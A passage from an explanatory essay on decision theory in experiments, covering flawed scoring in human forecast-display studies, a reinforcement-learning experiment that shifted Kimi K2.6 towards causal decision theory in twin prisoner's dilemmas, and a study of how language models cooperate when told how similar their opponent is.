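The scoring was often unclear too. In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers judged decisions by a different rule from the one they used to pay people. In one of Hullman and colleagues' invented examples, a participant earns $0.50 for booking a flight that leaves on time and loses $1 for booking one that is late. If she declines to book, she loses $0.50 when the flight is on time and earns $0.80 when it is late. Suppose a flight has a 40% chance of being late. Booking is worth 0.6 × $0.50 − 0.4 × $1 = −$0.10 on average, and declining is worth −0.6 × $0.50 + 0.4 × $0.80 = $0.02, so she should decline. But if the researchers count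 correct forecasts, they will mark her wrong whenever the flight is on time, which is 60% of the time, even though declining pays more on average.

Another of their examples is a study of ways to display election forecasts. Each participant supports a candidate in each of ten races, sees a forecast for each race, and decides whether to vote, which costs nothing. She earns $0.25 whenever her candidate wins a simulated election. The simulation draws the result from the forecast and ignores her vote, but the instructions leave this unclear. The researchers who ran the study find that one display makes people's voting depend more on how close the race is, and conclude that this display leads to better decisions.

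That conclusion doesn't follow on either reading of the instructions. A participant who thinks her vote might help should vote every time, because voting is free. One who thinks it has no effect has no reason to prefer either voting or staying at home. Neither participant has a reason to vote only in close races.

Hullman and colleagues repair the design by charging $0.25 to vote and paying $0.50 for a win.

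| | Candidate loses | Candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | −$0.25 | $0.25 |
| Don't vote | $0 | $0.50 |

They also tell participants how the simulation works. Staying at home is then better by $0.25 whatever the forecast, so the problem has a best answer. But the problem no longer suits the researchers' purpose, because anyone who understands it never votes. Hullman and colleagues point out that the number of votes would measure confusion about the task.

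To study the displays, the researchers would need to use a simulation in which votes can change the result and charge less for voting. At $0.25, a vote is worth casting only if it raises the candidate's chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points. At $0.01, the threshold is two points, and a good display could help people judge which races are close enough to be worth voting in.

Participants may misunderstand even a complete description, so Hullman and colleagues treat any test for a bias as also testing whether people understood the task. When a problem is incomplete, a randomised comparison can still show that a display changed people's choices, but not that the choices were bad.

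### Training a model against its own copies

With a language model, a researcher can ask the same question a thousand times and read the reasoning before each answer. The online research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment on Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well.

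The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a Prisoner's Dilemma against another copy of the model that was reading the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to keep their price or cut it. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and the score depends only on whether the haikus mention a river. Half the prompts used the payoffs from the earlier version of the game, where a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. In the other half, a player who defected against a cooperator got 10 instead of 2.

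At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

| | Total against the other 15 | Average | Difference from the group's average of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cooperator | 11 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 7 | 0.47 | −0.28 |
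| Each defector | 12 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 24 | 1.60 | +0.85 |

The same thing happens in any mixed group. If k answers cooperate, each cooperator's total is (k − 1) − (16 − k) = 2k − 17, and each defector's is 2k. Defectors always score 17 points more, so training makes defection more common. The group's average score, k/16, falls towards zero as defection spreads, but training subtracts that average from each score, so the decline doesn't affect the comparison. If all 16 answers are the same, every score equals the average and training reinforces neither choice.

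The scoring compares each answer with the alternatives while holding the other 15 fixed, much as CDT holds the other player's choice fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues had earlier studied how simpler learning algorithms behave in such problems. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that the result depends on the copies making their random choices separately. If they shared randomness and always chose alike, every cooperator would score 1 and every defector 0, so training would favour cooperation.

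After 70 training steps, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. It chose CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. Its other answers had mostly been FDT and related theories, not EDT.

They also used a published set of questions about decision theory. One part has agreed answers, and the trained model got just under 90% of them right, so it still retained a good deal of information about the theories. Another part has 130 questions about attitudes, and an answer can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers changed from EDT only to CDT only, and two changed the other way. If each change had been equally likely to go either way by chance, a split this lopsided would occur about five times in a million.

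Most of the 24 answers were about particular situations, such as games with copies, predictors or several parties. Only three were about abstract questions, as were both of the answers that moved towards EDT. The evidence that training changed Kimi's abstract views therefore comes mainly from the open question about which theory is correct.

The wording of a question also made a large difference to whether the trained model favoured CDT. Kimi called cooperating with a copy irrational in none of 20 tries before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when the researchers asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, Kimi answered no all 20 times, before and after training. Most of the forum's users favour cooperating, and Kimi tended to end up agreeing with them in its reasoning on this question.

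### Which game did the training score?

One commenter on the Kimi experiment, who generally prefers FDT, thought FDT should probably recommend defecting in this setting too. If so, defecting would not show that the model had moved from FDT to CDT.

In the game that half the prompts describe, where defecting against a cooperator pays 2, the commenter's view looks wrong. Suppose both copies cooperate with probability p and make their random choices separately. Each can expect:

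p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 = p

This is highest when p is 1, so FDT recommends always cooperating.

But the prompts mention only points won against one other copy, while in training each answer was scored by its difference from the group's average. Those differences always add up to zero. If all 16 copies cooperate, or all 16 defect, each gets zero. In a mixed group, defectors finish above zero and cooperators below. An agent who wanted training to reinforce her answer could therefore never lose by defecting, even if she knew that every copy reasoned as she did, so FDT has no reason to recommend cooperation in that game. Whether defecting conflicts with FDT depends on whether the model is answering the game in the prompt or the one used in training.

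The prompts with a prize of 10 raise another difficulty. If each copy cooperates with probability p, its expected payoff is 9p − 8p², which is highest at p = 9/16. Copies that follow this policy average about 2.5 each, compared with 1 if they always cooperate. So even on the game as described, FDT recommends defecting 7/16 of the time if the model can randomise. The Kimi researchers make the same point about a prize of 4, where the best probability of cooperating is 75%. They also suggest that a model which chose the best policy for all its copies would always cooperate in their experiment, leaving no defections to reinforce, but that is true only of the 16 prompts with a prize of 2.

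EDT's recommendation is also unclear from the prompts, because they don't specify how often copies make the same choice. If the model knows exactly how often it cooperates, it learns nothing new about its copy from its present choice, and EDT recommends defecting. If it thinks it either always cooperates or always defects, but doesn't know which, it can infer from its choice what the copy will do, and EDT recommends cooperating. A single answer of "defect" is therefore compatible with all three procedures.

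Samples of Kimi's reasoning give a little evidence that training changed how it evaluates the game, not what it thinks the game is. In an early answer about the price cards, Kimi reasoned that its copy would make the same choice, and held its price. In an answer from the end of training, it again noted that the other player was a copy, but argued that its own choice couldn't influence the copy, and slashed its price. But the commenter suggested another explanation for the shift towards CDT. CDT has the most straightforward argument for defecting, and people associate it with defection, so training a model to defect could make it name CDT more often without making it use CDT elsewhere.

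The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple setting that made it easy to observe, and they think commercial models are very unlikely to train on such direct versions of the game. More varied training with several agents might push towards CDT more weakly, and developers might be able to override the effect with other training. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

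### Telling models how similar they are

Kimi's opponent was always an exact copy. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They tested nine models on a Prisoner's Dilemma and collected ten answers from each model at each level. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 3 and the other got nothing.

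When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected almost every time. Adding a similarity score affected the models very differently.

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, full cooperation from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
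| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls back to none |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |

At a score of 100%, EDT and FDT recommend cooperating if the model takes the score to mean that both players will reason their way to the same choice. CDT recommends defecting. GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning often fits CDT, because the model treats the other player as a separate decision-maker it can't control. The six models in the first row seem closer to EDT or FDT, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between those two.

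The researchers first had to clarify the word "similar". In their original prompt, they told the model "you are X% similar to your opponent". In some answers, the model interpreted this as similarity in style or values. In others, it interpreted X% as the chance that the two players' answers were correlated, or as the chance that both answers came from the same probability distribution. The researchers rewrote the prompt to define the score as a measure of how similarly the players reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem.

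The new wording still doesn't specify what a score of 70% implies about the other player's choice. It could mean a 70% chance that the other player makes the same choice as the model and a 30% chance that it makes the opposite one. EDT then recommends defecting, because the threshold for cooperating is 75%, as in the earlier version of the game. (Every payoff is 1 higher here, which doesn't change the threshold.) The score could also mean a 70% chance that the other player copies the model's choice and a 30% chance that it defects regardless. Cooperating is then worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and defecting is worth 1, so EDT recommends cooperating. On this reading, the threshold is 50%.

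Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, though the assumption that a dissimilar player would defect was much more common than the assumption that it would do the opposite. The scores at which the six models began to cooperate fully, between 60% and 80%, don't clearly favour either. In a further test that separates the two more clearly, the researchers raised the benefit of the other player's cooperation by 3, so mutual cooperation paid 5 and defecting against a cooperator paid 6. This lowers the threshold for cooperating to 20% if a dissimilar player always defects, but only to 60% if it always does the opposite. With benefits raised by 3 or by 7, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once scores reached 10% to 30%, which fits the assumption that a dissimilar player defects.

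Larger benefits could also have appealed to a model that cared about the other player. To check for this, the researchers had another language model search the models' reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. It rarely found concern for the players' joint welfare. Arguments that similar reasoners will make the same choice became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers.

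In those tests, the researchers made up the similarity scores. To measure actual similarity, they gave five of the models 150 questions from each of four sets, on moral dilemmas, personality, Newcomb-like problems and expert-level knowledge. They then calculated a score in two ways. First, they compared two models' answers directly, usually by counting how often they agreed. Second, they showed one model the other's answers and reasoning and asked it to judge how similar they were. The researchers didn't show the judging model its own answers or tell it that the score would affect a later game.

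The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing only the score. An average payoff of 1 means everyone defected, and 2 means everyone cooperated.

| Questions used to measure similarity | Payoff with scores from comparing answers | Payoff with scores from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
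| Expert-level knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models often gave different answers to the expert-level questions, so the first method produced low scores and the models nearly always defected. When they judged one another's work, they considered themselves much more alike and cooperated far more.

Neither method gives the separate probabilities for cooperating and defecting that EDT needs. Two models may agree on most moral dilemmas only because the answers are obvious. Agreement on an exam is even less relevant to how a model will play this game.

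Kundu and colleagues repeated the test with made-up similarity scores, this time naming a source for each. Cooperation was about the same for nearly all the sources, even though the prompt encouraged the models to consider whether the source was relevant. Some scores supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which are no evidence of how another player will choose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored those scores, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some trials where the prompt mentioned a similarity score but listed it as unavailable.

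None of the three procedures recommends cooperating based on a coin-toss score unless the agent has another reason to think the players' choices are linked. The models may have assumed such a link, or they may have responded to being told that they were similar. Cooperation at a high score therefore doesn't establish that a model is using EDT or FDT, even when its written reasoning includes the kind of argument those theories would support.
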